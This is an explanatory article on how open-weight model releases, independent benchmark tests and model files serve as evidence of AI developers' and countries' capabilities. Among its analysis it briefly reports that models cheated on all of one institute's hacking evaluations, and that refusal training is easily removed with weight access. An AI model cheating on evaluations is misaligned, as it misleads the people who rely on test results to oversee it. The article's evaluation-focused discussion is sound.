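# Open-weight model releases as evidence of a developer's or state's AI capability

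## What a downloadable model is, and what it can be evidence of

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. AI developers do most of their work in private, and a published model is one of the few things that a rival company, a foreign government or a university laboratory can examine directly. People therefore treat releases as evidence of how capable a developer or country has become. The strength of that evidence depends on what the files contain and what the developer may have withheld.

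A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how likely each possible next token is. The weights are the numbers in that function that training has set. "Parameters" is a slightly broader term, but in practice people use the two interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* counts three components in a model: the architecture, which determines how the numbers combine; the parameters; and the code for running the model.

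A model's weights are stored as very large files of numbers. The programmer Simon Willison's blog post *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026) lists GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, at 753 billion parameters and 1.51 terabytes, or two bytes per parameter. Six weeks later another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published Kimi K3, which has nearly four times as many parameters, 2.8 trillion, but whose files total only 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The files are this small because Moonshot AI stores the weights in a four-bit format, while the older practice is to use sixteen bits, according to *Kimi K3*, the company's model card (the document a developer publishes alongside a model).

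Large models now come with two sizes, the total number of parameters and the number active for any given token. According to the same card, Kimi K3 contains 896 blocks called experts and uses 16 of them per token, so only 104 billion of its parameters are active. The total largely determines how much memory a user needs, and the active number how much computing each token takes.

News reports often confuse "open-weight" with "open-source". Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, weights are open source only if they come with the code that produced them and information about the training data. The best-known releases don't meet this definition. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models but keeps the training data private and restricts use, as The Decoder pointed out. EMARKETER's *OpenAI joins AWS ranks with new open-weight models* describes OpenAI's gpt-oss models as only the final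 trained parameters. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, releases its V4 models under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive software licences, but DeepSeek (2026), the V4 model card, describes the training data only in general terms, as public material from the internet and datasets licensed from third parties. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires larger businesses that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement, and Willison gives the company some credit for consistently calling the model "open weight".

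Without the training data and code, outsiders who use a release as evidence can measure what the model does but cannot rerun its training. They have to infer what the training cost and whether the developer used another company's model in the process.

### From training run to downloadable files

Development usually begins with long training on a huge body of text, which produces a base model that continues text well but follows instructions poorly. Post-training then turns this into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent that can operate software. In DeepSeek's account of V4, post-training uses question-and-answer pairs that its researchers write by hand or generate automatically. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

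Throughout this process, the developer saves checkpoints, each a version of the weights at one moment. It can start using any useful checkpoint internally straight away, and can keep it in-house for as long as it likes. Often the developer then offers a hosted service, where customers send text to its computers and receive text back without access to the weights. A closed model is released no further than this, and may never be offered as a service at all. With an open-weight model, the developer also uploads the model files, usually to Hugging Face, a public repository for models.

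The last step, from customer access to published weights, can be quick. Z.ai offered GLM-5.2 to subscribers on 13 June 2026 and published the weights three days later. The interval was eleven days for Kimi K3, counting from the 16 July launch date given in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, and twelve days for its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The public dates do not show how long the companies had used these models internally before offering them to customers.

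A developer can release a new model without training a new base model. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from K3 by replacing some of the layers and running a large round of reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The two models are the same size, but Moonshot told The Tribune that it used considerably more computing power for K3.1 Pro's post-training (*Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

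Much of the public evidence comes from nine models released between 2024 and 2026. Meta, OpenAI and Amazon are American companies, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI are Chinese.

| Model | Developer | Weights public | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 23 July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
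| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 5 August 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 5 August 2025 | 21 billion | 3.6 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 24 April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June 2026 | 753 billion | 40 billion |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 27 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 4 November 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
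| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 1 December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion |

The sizes are slightly uncertain. For GLM-5.2, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 753 billion parameters in the files, while Z.ai's headline figure for the family is 744 billion. The figure of 40 billion active parameters comes from Z.ai's description of GLM-5, an earlier model with the same design.

### Which "best" model?

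Discussions of releases can easily confuse different meanings of "best" model. A developer's best open-weight model is the most capable one that outsiders can download. The developer's internal frontier is the most capable system it has on a given day, released or not, and its internal gap is the difference between the two. The public frontier is the most capable model that outsiders anywhere can use on that day, by download or through a service. The national frontier is the most capable system that any developer or government agency in a country holds.

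Suppose it is 1 March and one perfect test, scored out of 100, measures everything of interest. Northlake and Orrin are companies in country A, Pell is a company in country B, and nobody else builds models.

| | Best open-weight model | Best hosted model | Best internal system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northlake (country A) | 60 | 68 | 75 |
| Orrin (country A) | none | 72 | 83 |
| Pell (country B) | none | 78 | 80 |

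The public frontier is Pell's service, at 78. Northlake's internal frontier is 75, and its downloadable model scores 60, so its internal gap is 15 points. Country A's national frontier is 83, set by a company that has never published any weights. An analyst in country B who downloads Northlake's model, correctly scores it at 60 and compares it with Pell's 78 might report that country A is well behind. That conclusion would be wrong, because country A has the strongest system in the world.

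Real cases show similar mismatches. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked models on a common index as of 3 December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, ranked first among publicly available models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, ranked first among open-weight models, and Amazon Ergo was the highest-ranked American open-weight model. Anyone who judged the United States by Ergo alone would have put it behind China, even though the top publicly available model was American. Chinese open-weight models may likewise understate China's capability. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* observed in mid-2026 that Alibaba and ByteDance were keeping their top products closed.

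### A minimum without a maximum

A release establishes that, by its date, the developer had a system able to do at least what testers can get the published weights to do. If the same checkpoint was already running as a hosted service, the developer had that system by the time the service began. The same reasoning applies to countries, since a country has at least what its strongest developer has. A release doesn't establish how much of the capability is the developer's own work, because a strong model can owe much to someone else's through distillation (training on another model's outputs) or through fine-tuning weights that another company published.

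This reasoning sets no upper limit on capability. A strong release can refute the belief that a developer is far behind, but a weak release or no release at all cannot confirm it.

The distance between what testers measure and what the developer really has breaks down into parts that call for different kinds of evidence. Let *F*(*t*) be the developer's internal frontier on the day of release, and *F*(*s*) its internal frontier on the earlier day when it finished the checkpoint it later published. Let *R* be the most that the published weights can do when someone gets the best out of them, and *M* the score that testers actually obtain. Then:

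*F*(*t*) − *M* = [*F*(*t*) − *F*(*s*)] + [*F*(*s*) − *R*] + [*R* − *M*]

The first bracket is the capability the developer gained between finishing the checkpoint and releasing it. The second is the gap that arises when the developer already had a better model at the time it finished that checkpoint but chose to publish the weaker one. The last is ability that is in the weights but that testers failed to elicit. In the invented example, Northlake's internal frontier is 75. If it was 70 when Northlake finished the model it published, that model's true score is 60, and testers measure only 54, then the 21-point shortfall consists of 5 points from the delay, 10 from the choice of model and 6 from incomplete elicitation.

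Outsiders see only *M*. They can raise *M* towards *R* by working harder on the files, but the files cannot reveal *F*(*s*) or *F*(*t*). Those two brackets make up the internal gap, and estimating them takes evidence from outside the release, such as company statements, leaks and the timing of later products. If the test questions were in the training data, *M* can be higher than the model's true ability, and then even the minimum is wrong. Testers therefore prefer held-out questions that no developer has seen.

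Raschka dates models by their public release, and he adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

A developer's choices about a released model are usually hard to observe, but Moonshot disclosed one. It removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the published model solves 81% of the problems on a hard cybersecurity test, against 90.5% for a version without the restriction. Both figures come from Moonshot, and IT之家 notes in its table of results that the test is internal, so outsiders cannot check even the lower figure with the weights alone. They can run their own hacking tests on the published model, but not on the unrestricted version. A tester with the files but no press coverage could not have known that the stronger version existed.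 OpenAI made a plainer choice with gpt-oss. ETCentric's *Open-Weight Models Are a First from OpenAI in AWS Catalog* (2025) describes the two models as lower-cost and compares the larger with o4-mini, one of the smaller reasoning models OpenAI was then selling.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the hacking skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges that the results probably understate the open models' abilities slightly, because the institute did not tune its set-up to elicit their best performance. "Slightly" is AISI's own estimate, and it is hard to be sure of it without tuning the set-up and testing the models again.

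### What holding the files adds

A closed model on a public service also shows a minimum level of capability, since customers can test it. Having the weights makes that minimum more certain and sometimes higher.

Part of the reason is that a downloaded checkpoint does not change, and the developer cannot recall it once copies are in circulation, so a sceptic can repeat a test years later. The operator of a hosted service can replace the model, add filters or send some requests to another model. When Moonshot compared Kimi K3 with its rivals on one coding benchmark, the service switched away from Claude Fable 5, the model Moonshot meant to test, on 35% of the tasks. Moonshot acknowledged that this may have lowered the score.

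A sceptic repeating a test needs to know exactly which files the first tester used. DeepSeek released another V4 Pro checkpoint on 13 August 2026, which NVIDIA (2026) lists at 1.65 trillion parameters, so the name "DeepSeek V4 Pro" no longer identifies a single model. Amazon published Ergo in three number formats, and the three versions may score differently.

Downloadable weights also allow private testing. Questions sent to a developer's service end up on the developer's computers, which is a problem for a government that wants to keep its questions secret and reuse them. With the weights, as AISI notes, no data needs to return to the provider. But testers need hardware that can run the model. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a device with 16 gigabytes of memory, while Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* lists a minimum of four NVIDIA GB300 data-centre chips for Ergo's most compact version and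 sixteen for the full-precision one. Testers without such machines can rent a copy from a hosting company, but they lose some privacy and some certainty about what they are testing.

A hosted service generally returns only text, but someone with the model's files can also see its design, follow its calculations from layer to layer, and compare its weights with those of other published models. That comparison can provide evidence of where the model came from.

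Finally, whoever has the weights can train them further. A model may refuse a task it can do, and a tester who sees only the refusal will score it too low. AISI found that refusal training is often easy to undo with access to the weights. Retraining can therefore bring *M* closer to *R*, but it also makes *R* harder to determine. Moonshot turned K3 into a stronger model with much more post-training, and in principle a rich outsider could have tried the same with the published files. The more training an outsider adds, the weaker the result is as evidence of what the developer had on the day of release, because more of the ability is the outsider's work.

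## Independent tests of released models

Developers usually publish a table of scores when they release a model. The developer chooses the tests, settings and rival models in that table, and it wants its own model to look good. With open weights, other people can check the scores. Two government institutes, AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Department of Commerce, now do so regularly. CAISI has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, but its studies of released models appeared under the old name.

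### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek published the weights of V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, and CAISI (2026) released its test results a week later. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers, so it did not depend on DeepSeek's service or anyone else's copy. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings, including the system prompt (instructions that come before every request), the amount of randomness in the answers and the highest level of reasoning effort.

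An outsider who installs a model this large can easily make a mistake without noticing, and the model then scores lower than it should. To check for this, CAISI ran GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, and reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported. The check was sensible but narrow, because GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice. A faulty set-up could pass it and still fail on long tasks with many steps, where V4 Pro later did worst.

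For those long tasks, the model works as an agent, which means it issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. CAISI ran every model in the same simple agent program and gave each the same budget of one million "weighted" tokens on two of the benchmarks and half a million on a third. Text the model writes counts in full, text it reads for the first time counts at 25%, and text it rereads counts at 2% each time.

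CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains. Two of the benchmarks were held out. PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language. The other is a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 that its makers call "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen the questions. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved. GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's newest model, and Claude Opus 4.6 was an Anthropic model from February.

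| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (held out) | Software engineering | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held out) | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96 | 91 | 90 |
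| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 |

On six of the nine, V4 Pro is within seven points of GPT-5.5. On the other three it is 33 to 39 points behind. It would be natural to blame secrecy, since both held-out tests are among those three. But the widest gap is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a collection of hacking puzzles that CAISI describes as public. (CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score there from a subset of the puzzles.)

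### From nine scores to one number

To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. Exam boards often have to compare pupils who answered different questions, some harder than others. The method takes the whole record of right and wrong answers and estimates two things from it at once, the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question. CAISI treats models as pupils and benchmark tasks as questions. In the simple version it uses, the probability that a model solves a task is

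*p* = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Rearranging gives

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *e*^(θ − δ)

If two models attempt the same task, dividing one model's odds of success by the other's cancels the task's difficulty, δ, and leaves *e* raised to the difference in capability. So a given lead in capability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task.

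CAISI reports capability on a scale where every 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 has about 12.5 times (3^2.3) V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time, and nearly 60% of the time on tasks that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time.

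The figure of 12.5 is approximate, partly because "triple" is rounded. CAISI's later report on GLM-5.2 describes the scale as a tenfold increase per 400 points, which makes the same gap about 14 times the odds. Each score also has a margin of error of 28 points. If those errors are independent, the true factor could be from about 10 to 16.

A bigger worry is the assumption that one number can describe a model. Under that assumption, Opus 4.6's score of 999 means its odds of success should be about three times V4 Pro's on every task. Opus 4.6 got 95% on the PUMaC mathematics problems, which is odds of 19 to 1. V4 Pro's odds should then be a little over 6 to 1, or about 86% if the problems were all equally hard, but it scored 96%. V4 Pro is better at competition mathematics than its overall score implies, and worse at rewriting software.

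### Two months behind, or eight?

Published estimates differ on how far V4 Pro trailed the leading models. In DeepSeek's own benchmark table, it looks about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, released roughly two months earlier. In the accompanying text, DeepSeek put the lag at 3 to 6 months. CAISI found the model similar to GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

Another independent tester, Artificial Analysis, got results close to DeepSeek's table, so the earlier independent test does not settle whether DeepSeek overstated its model's performance. Artificial Analysis runs models through a fixed set of benchmarks and combines the results into an index. Its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave V4 Pro 52 and GPT-5.5 60. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal web page that converts this index into time, puts V4 Pro level with an Anthropic model released 2.2 months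 before it. At the time, most of the index's questions were public.

The choice of tests matters more here than who ran them. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's nine benchmarks, all in science or mathematics. A table limited to those subjects would show the two models level. The three widest gaps in CAISI's results are on tests that DeepSeek's report did not feature.

CAISI's choice of benchmarks is also open to objection. CAISI weights each domain equally, and each benchmark equally within its domain. Cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each among the nine, so each of those counts for a fifth of the total, while each of the three mathematics benchmarks counts for a fifteenth. Those two and PortBench, which counts for a tenth, are the three on which V4 Pro did worst, and together they make up half the total. CAISI built two of the three itself, and outsiders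 cannot check whether PortBench contains questions that happen to suit American models.

CAISI also has an interest in the result. It is part of the department responsible for promoting American commerce. Its announcement of its first study of DeepSeek's models, in 2025, led with "shortcomings and risks" and warned of possible dangers to US national security.

CAISI replies that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select tests based on results. That rules out the most obvious form of cherry-picking, such as running twenty tests and publishing only the nine that the Chinese model lost, but it doesn't rule out a suite that favoured the strengths of American models from the start. The suite also changes between studies, as the July report on GLM-5.2 shows.

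Still, the eight-month estimate deserves to be taken seriously. CAISI also published findings that favoured DeepSeek, including that V4 Pro cost less to run on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability. CAISI had also found a similar pattern in late 2025, when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on well-known benchmarks, without PortBench or the ARC puzzles. Kimi narrowly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, 93.1% to 91.8%, but scored far lower on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, 40.0% to 73.5%. Eight months is a fair estimate of V4 Pro's distance from the frontier on long or unfamiliar tasks, though DeepSeek's estimate of two months is closer for exam questions.

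### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI also tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judges it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The assessment puts its overall capability near that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability near that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. GLM-5.2 therefore trailed those models by about six months overall and four months in cybersecurity.

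The drop from V4 Pro's eight-month lag to GLM-5.2's six months may not reflect rapid catching up, because CAISI changed its tests between the two studies. It dropped the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, one of V4 Pro's weakest tests, and added a new hacking benchmark, ExploitBench. On PortBench, which was in both studies, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and V4 Pro 43.8%, a difference well within the margin of error.

Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. GLM-5.2 also trailed Opus 4.8 on the public SWE-bench Verified, scoring 75% to Opus 4.8's 87%, so PortBench's secrecy does not explain the whole discrepancy.

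AISI tested the same two open-weight models on 70 of its 96 "narrow" hacking tasks, each of which tests a specific skill. Eighteen of the 70 are for people with technical training but little experience of security, 25 are at apprentice level, 19 at practitioner level and eight at expert level. Every model had five attempts at each task. AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and that V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which is five months older. Two institutes using different tasks therefore found GLM-5.2's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6, which is better evidence than either result alone.

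AISI also tests models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so scores on it do not directly show how a model would perform against well-protected networks. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also seven months older and was not a leading model in this field even when it was new.

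The lag is longer on the network than on the narrow tasks, but AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than tasks. AISI also cannot tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped. It may have lacked a particular hacking skill or been unable to sustain a long plan. The difference matters for judging the developer's general progress, because an inability to sustain long plans would hurt the model in every kind of agent work.

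The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together, while it was available only as a hosted service, and published preliminary results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 reached the benchmark's highest milestone on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20. On the simulated network, K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5.

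GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score differed by nearly three points from the 21.4% in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier. The institutes' estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone, because the way K3 was hosted at the time limited what they could run. They give this estimate a wider margin of error than those for the other models.

K3 completed the whole network in one of its ten runs. That run is better evidence of the model's capability than the average of 17 steps, because it shows that the model can do the whole task at least sometimes. How often it can do so is much less certain, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The best closed models finished in six or seven of ten runs.

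Other tests of hacking ability have found similar or smaller gaps. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at the research organisation Epoch AI, found much the same lag as AISI for a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports results from the testing company Vals, which ran a DeepSeek model on two simulated corporate networks. The model completed 73% of the tasks on average, compared with 81% for Daybreak, a cybersecurity model that OpenAI offers only to trusted partners. This eight-point gap and the much larger one on ExploitBench can both be accurate, because strong models can't differ much on a test that most of them largely pass.

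### How a new index quadrupled the gap

When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in late October 2026, the best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the best closed model to 12 points behind, though neither model had changed. The new version, v5, gives 60% of its weight to tests with private questions or answers, up from 45% in the previous version.

Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, 12 points ahead of the best model counted as open-weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had 46. But Moonshot had not yet released K3.1 Pro's weights. Among models that people could download on the day of the announcement, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 shared the best score, 32, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). They trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by 26 points.

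IT之家 attributes the widening largely to the private questions, which it believes removed gains that developers had made by training on public ones. The revision would certainly expose such training, but Artificial Analysis also changed much else at the same time. The table below compares the old weights with the new ones, which come from Artificial Analysis's description of its methods. The index is a weighted average, so a test with a weight of 15 contributes 15% of the final score.

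| Test | Private | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | yes | 15 | 15 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | yes | 15 | 15, revised |
| CritPt (physics research problems) | yes | 10 | 10, harder subset |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | yes | 5 | 5 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | yes | none | 15 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | no | 10 | 10 |
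| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | no | 10 | 10, revised |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | no | 10 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | no | none | 15 |
| GDPval-AA (office tasks) | no | 10 | none |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | no | 10 | none |
| AA-LCR (long texts) | no | 5 | none |

The scores that IT之家 lists do not fit well with training on known questions being the main reason open models lost ground, because they should then have lost the most on the private tests. On FrontierCode 2.0, the one private test new to the index, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, ahead of Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%. The most striking gaps IT之家 reports are on two tests that are not private. K3.1 Pro scored 37% on the revised Humanity's Last Exam, where Opus 5.5 scored 68%, and 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

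This doesn't fully clear the open models, because a newly released public test is nearly as unfamiliar as a secret one, and Terminal-Bench-Science is at version 0.1. Humanity's Last Exam has been public for much longer, though, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for the 31-point gap there.

Harder questions would widen the gap even if no model had been trained on the old ones. When every model gets nearly everything right, strong and weak models get similar scores, as on CAISI's three mathematics tests. Artificial Analysis cut questions that had become too easy from its knowledge test and kept only the hardest 40 of CritPt's 70 problems. Both changes spread the scores further apart. They also change the scale, so the old 3 points and the new 12 are not directly comparable.

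The new index also gives more weight to tasks that a model carries out as an agent. Their share rose from 40% to 60%, counting FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science among them. K3.1 Pro is 11 points behind GPT-6 Astra on the new index. If the index averages percentage scores without rescaling them, Terminal-Bench-Science accounts for more than 4 of those points, and without that test the gap would be about 8. K3.1 Pro has the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%, so giving that test more weight would have made the gap smaller.

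To separate the three causes, a tester would need to give the same models public and private questions of the same kind and difficulty. If open models' scores fell more than closed models' on the private questions, that would suggest training on known questions. The October revision changed familiarity, difficulty and subject at once, so no one can recover their separate effects from the totals. The private coding result and the large gaps on public tests suggest that difficulty and subject account for a good part of their combined effect.

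### Why a score can be too low

Cheating, like memorised questions, can raise a score above a model's real ability. AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, according to a summary on the AISI blog, so testers have to read what the model did as well as count its successes. Independent tests also sometimes score a model below its real ability, which is the safer error when estimating a developer's minimum capability.

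AISI made no special effort to bring out the open models' best performance. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 illustrates how much a small effort can affect scores. Z.ai recommends a short prompt for mathematics problems that asks for an explanation, a final answer and a level of confidence. The prompt contains no mathematics, but CAISI found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. A tester who gave every model the same plain prompt would have recorded GLM-5.2 as weaker at mathematics than it is.

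Test results also depend on how much computing the testers allow. A second summary on AISI's blog describes work in which raising the limits changed both the measured capability of agents and the apparent speed of progress. Such effects can be large. The closed model Opus 5.5 scores 23 points higher on the new Artificial Analysis index at its highest effort setting than at its lowest, a difference about twice its lead over K3.1 Pro. At its lowest setting, it would score around 35, well below K3.1 Pro.

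Refusals can also hide a model's ability. V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's narrow tasks, and the testers got around this by trying again. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it switched off the external safety filters on the closed models it used for comparison but left every model's trained refusals in place. The closed models in its tables are therefore slightly more capable at hacking than the public versions, which makes GLM-5.2's lag behind the public frontier look a little longer than it is.

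All of this may distort the lag less than it distorts the scores. If a plain set-up lowers an open model's score and a closed model's score equally, the gap between them is still about right. AISI has some evidence of this for its narrow tasks. When it repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens per task, each open model still matched the same closed models.

The same token limit costs different amounts with different models, however. At developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, a tester could run V4 Pro about seventy times. AISI gave V4 Pro ten attempts, so nobody knows how often it would get through the network in seventy.

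Artificial Analysis tests all models under the same conditions, some of which may be harder on open models. In GDP.pdf, a model that cannot take images receives only the extracted text of the documents. In AA-Briefcase, the graders are three closed language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Artificial Analysis uses three to limit how much any grader can favour models from its own family, but the panel has no open-weight model.

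CAISI tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models through cloud services, so it has to send its private questions to computers it doesn't control. There is no evidence that any developer has trained on these questions. If one did, its closed models would gain an advantage on the tests that testers trust most, and open models would appear further behind than they are.

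## What the files show about design and origin

Test results show what a model can do on particular tasks. Its files also hold evidence about how the developer designed it, how much it costs to run and, in part, where its abilities came from. Kimi K3 is a good example because Moonshot published a technical report with the weights, so readers can check one against the other.

A release normally includes a configuration file that lists the model's dimensions. Software needs these numbers to load the weights, so a developer cannot easily falsify them. The table compares K3 with Kimi K2, Moonshot's 2025 model, using figures from Moonshot AI's report on K3 and from *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a Chinese-language survey. Context length is how much text, in tokens, a model can process at once.

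| | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.04 trillion | 2.78 trillion | Memory needed to hold the model |
| Active parameters | 32.6 billion | 104.2 billion | Computing per token |
| Experts in a layer | 384 | 896 | Difficulty of sharing work among chips |
| Experts used per token | 8 | 16 | Computing per token |
| Context length | 128,000 | about 1 million | Memory needed for each conversation |

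The number of experts is some evidence of engineering skill. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a study of how to run the model faster, each chip in a set of eight would hold 112 of the 896 experts in a layer. If too many tokens go to experts on the same chip, that chip falls behind and the others wait for it. The model files show part of the remedy, which is a correction for each expert that raises or lowers its chance of selection. A rival can read the final corrections in the files but needs Moonshot's report to learn how the company set them.

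Each expert also has a built-in limit on its internal values. The formula multiplies two factors, one capped at 4 and the other at 25, so the product can never exceed 100. An engineer who saw this would guess that Moonshot had trouble with values growing out of control during training, and the company's report gives that as the reason for the limit.

### Checking K3's size

Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6 MXFP4*, the page for a converted copy of an earlier Kimi model, describes the four-bit number format that K3 also uses. Each weight takes four bits, and each group of 32 weights shares an eight-bit scale. That makes 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per parameter. If all of K3's parameters were in this format, the files should total

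2.8 trillion × 4.25 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.49 trillion bytes, or 1.49 terabytes.

The listing on Hugging Face gives 1.56 terabytes, about 70 gigabytes more. The likely reason is that Moonshot compressed only the experts. The dimensions in the model card make it possible to check this. Each expert consists of three grids of numbers, each 3,584 by 3,072, and 92 of the model's 93 layers contain experts. The experts therefore hold

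3 × 3,584 × 3,072 × 896 × 92 ≈ 2.72 trillion parameters.

Hugging Face's *Kimi K3 GGUF*, the page for another converted copy, gives the same figure and confirms that the remaining parameters are in a sixteen-bit format. The experts take up about 1.45 terabytes at 4.25 bits per parameter. The remaining parameters, just under 60 billion, add about 0.11 terabytes at two bytes each, for the listed total of 1.56 terabytes.

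The file sizes also reflect the design. The first file is 2.3 gigabytes, which is consistent with the one layer without experts. The files after it repeat a pattern of three at 17 gigabytes and one at 16.6. SemiAnalysis lists a different kind of attention at every fourth layer, so each of these files probably holds one layer.

A model's file size can settle disputes about the format of its weights. In a discussion on Hugging Face, a user who had written a hardware guide insisted that K3's weights were in a sixteen-bit format. Another user pointed out that the file size ruled this out, since 2.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each would take 5.6 terabytes. The first user then corrected the guide.

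The weights also showed that an earlier estimate of the model's active parameters was too low. Before their release, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated 50 billion, which matches 2.8 trillion multiplied by 16/896, the share of experts in use. The 16 chosen experts account for about 49 billion across all the layers, but every token also passes through the attention layers, two experts that are always on, and other shared parts, which bring the total to 104 billion. Relying on the expert count alone would have underestimated the computing per token by about half.

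Moonshot trained K3 to work with four-bit weights from the start of post-training, so that rounding the weights would do little harm. The earlier, longer stage of training presumably used more precise numbers. If so, Moonshot has, or once had, a higher-precision base model that it has not released.

### What K3 costs to run

For each token, the model multiplies every active parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations per parameter, so 104 billion active parameters require about 208 billion operations per token, compared with about 65 billion for K2. Attention adds more operations when the text is long.

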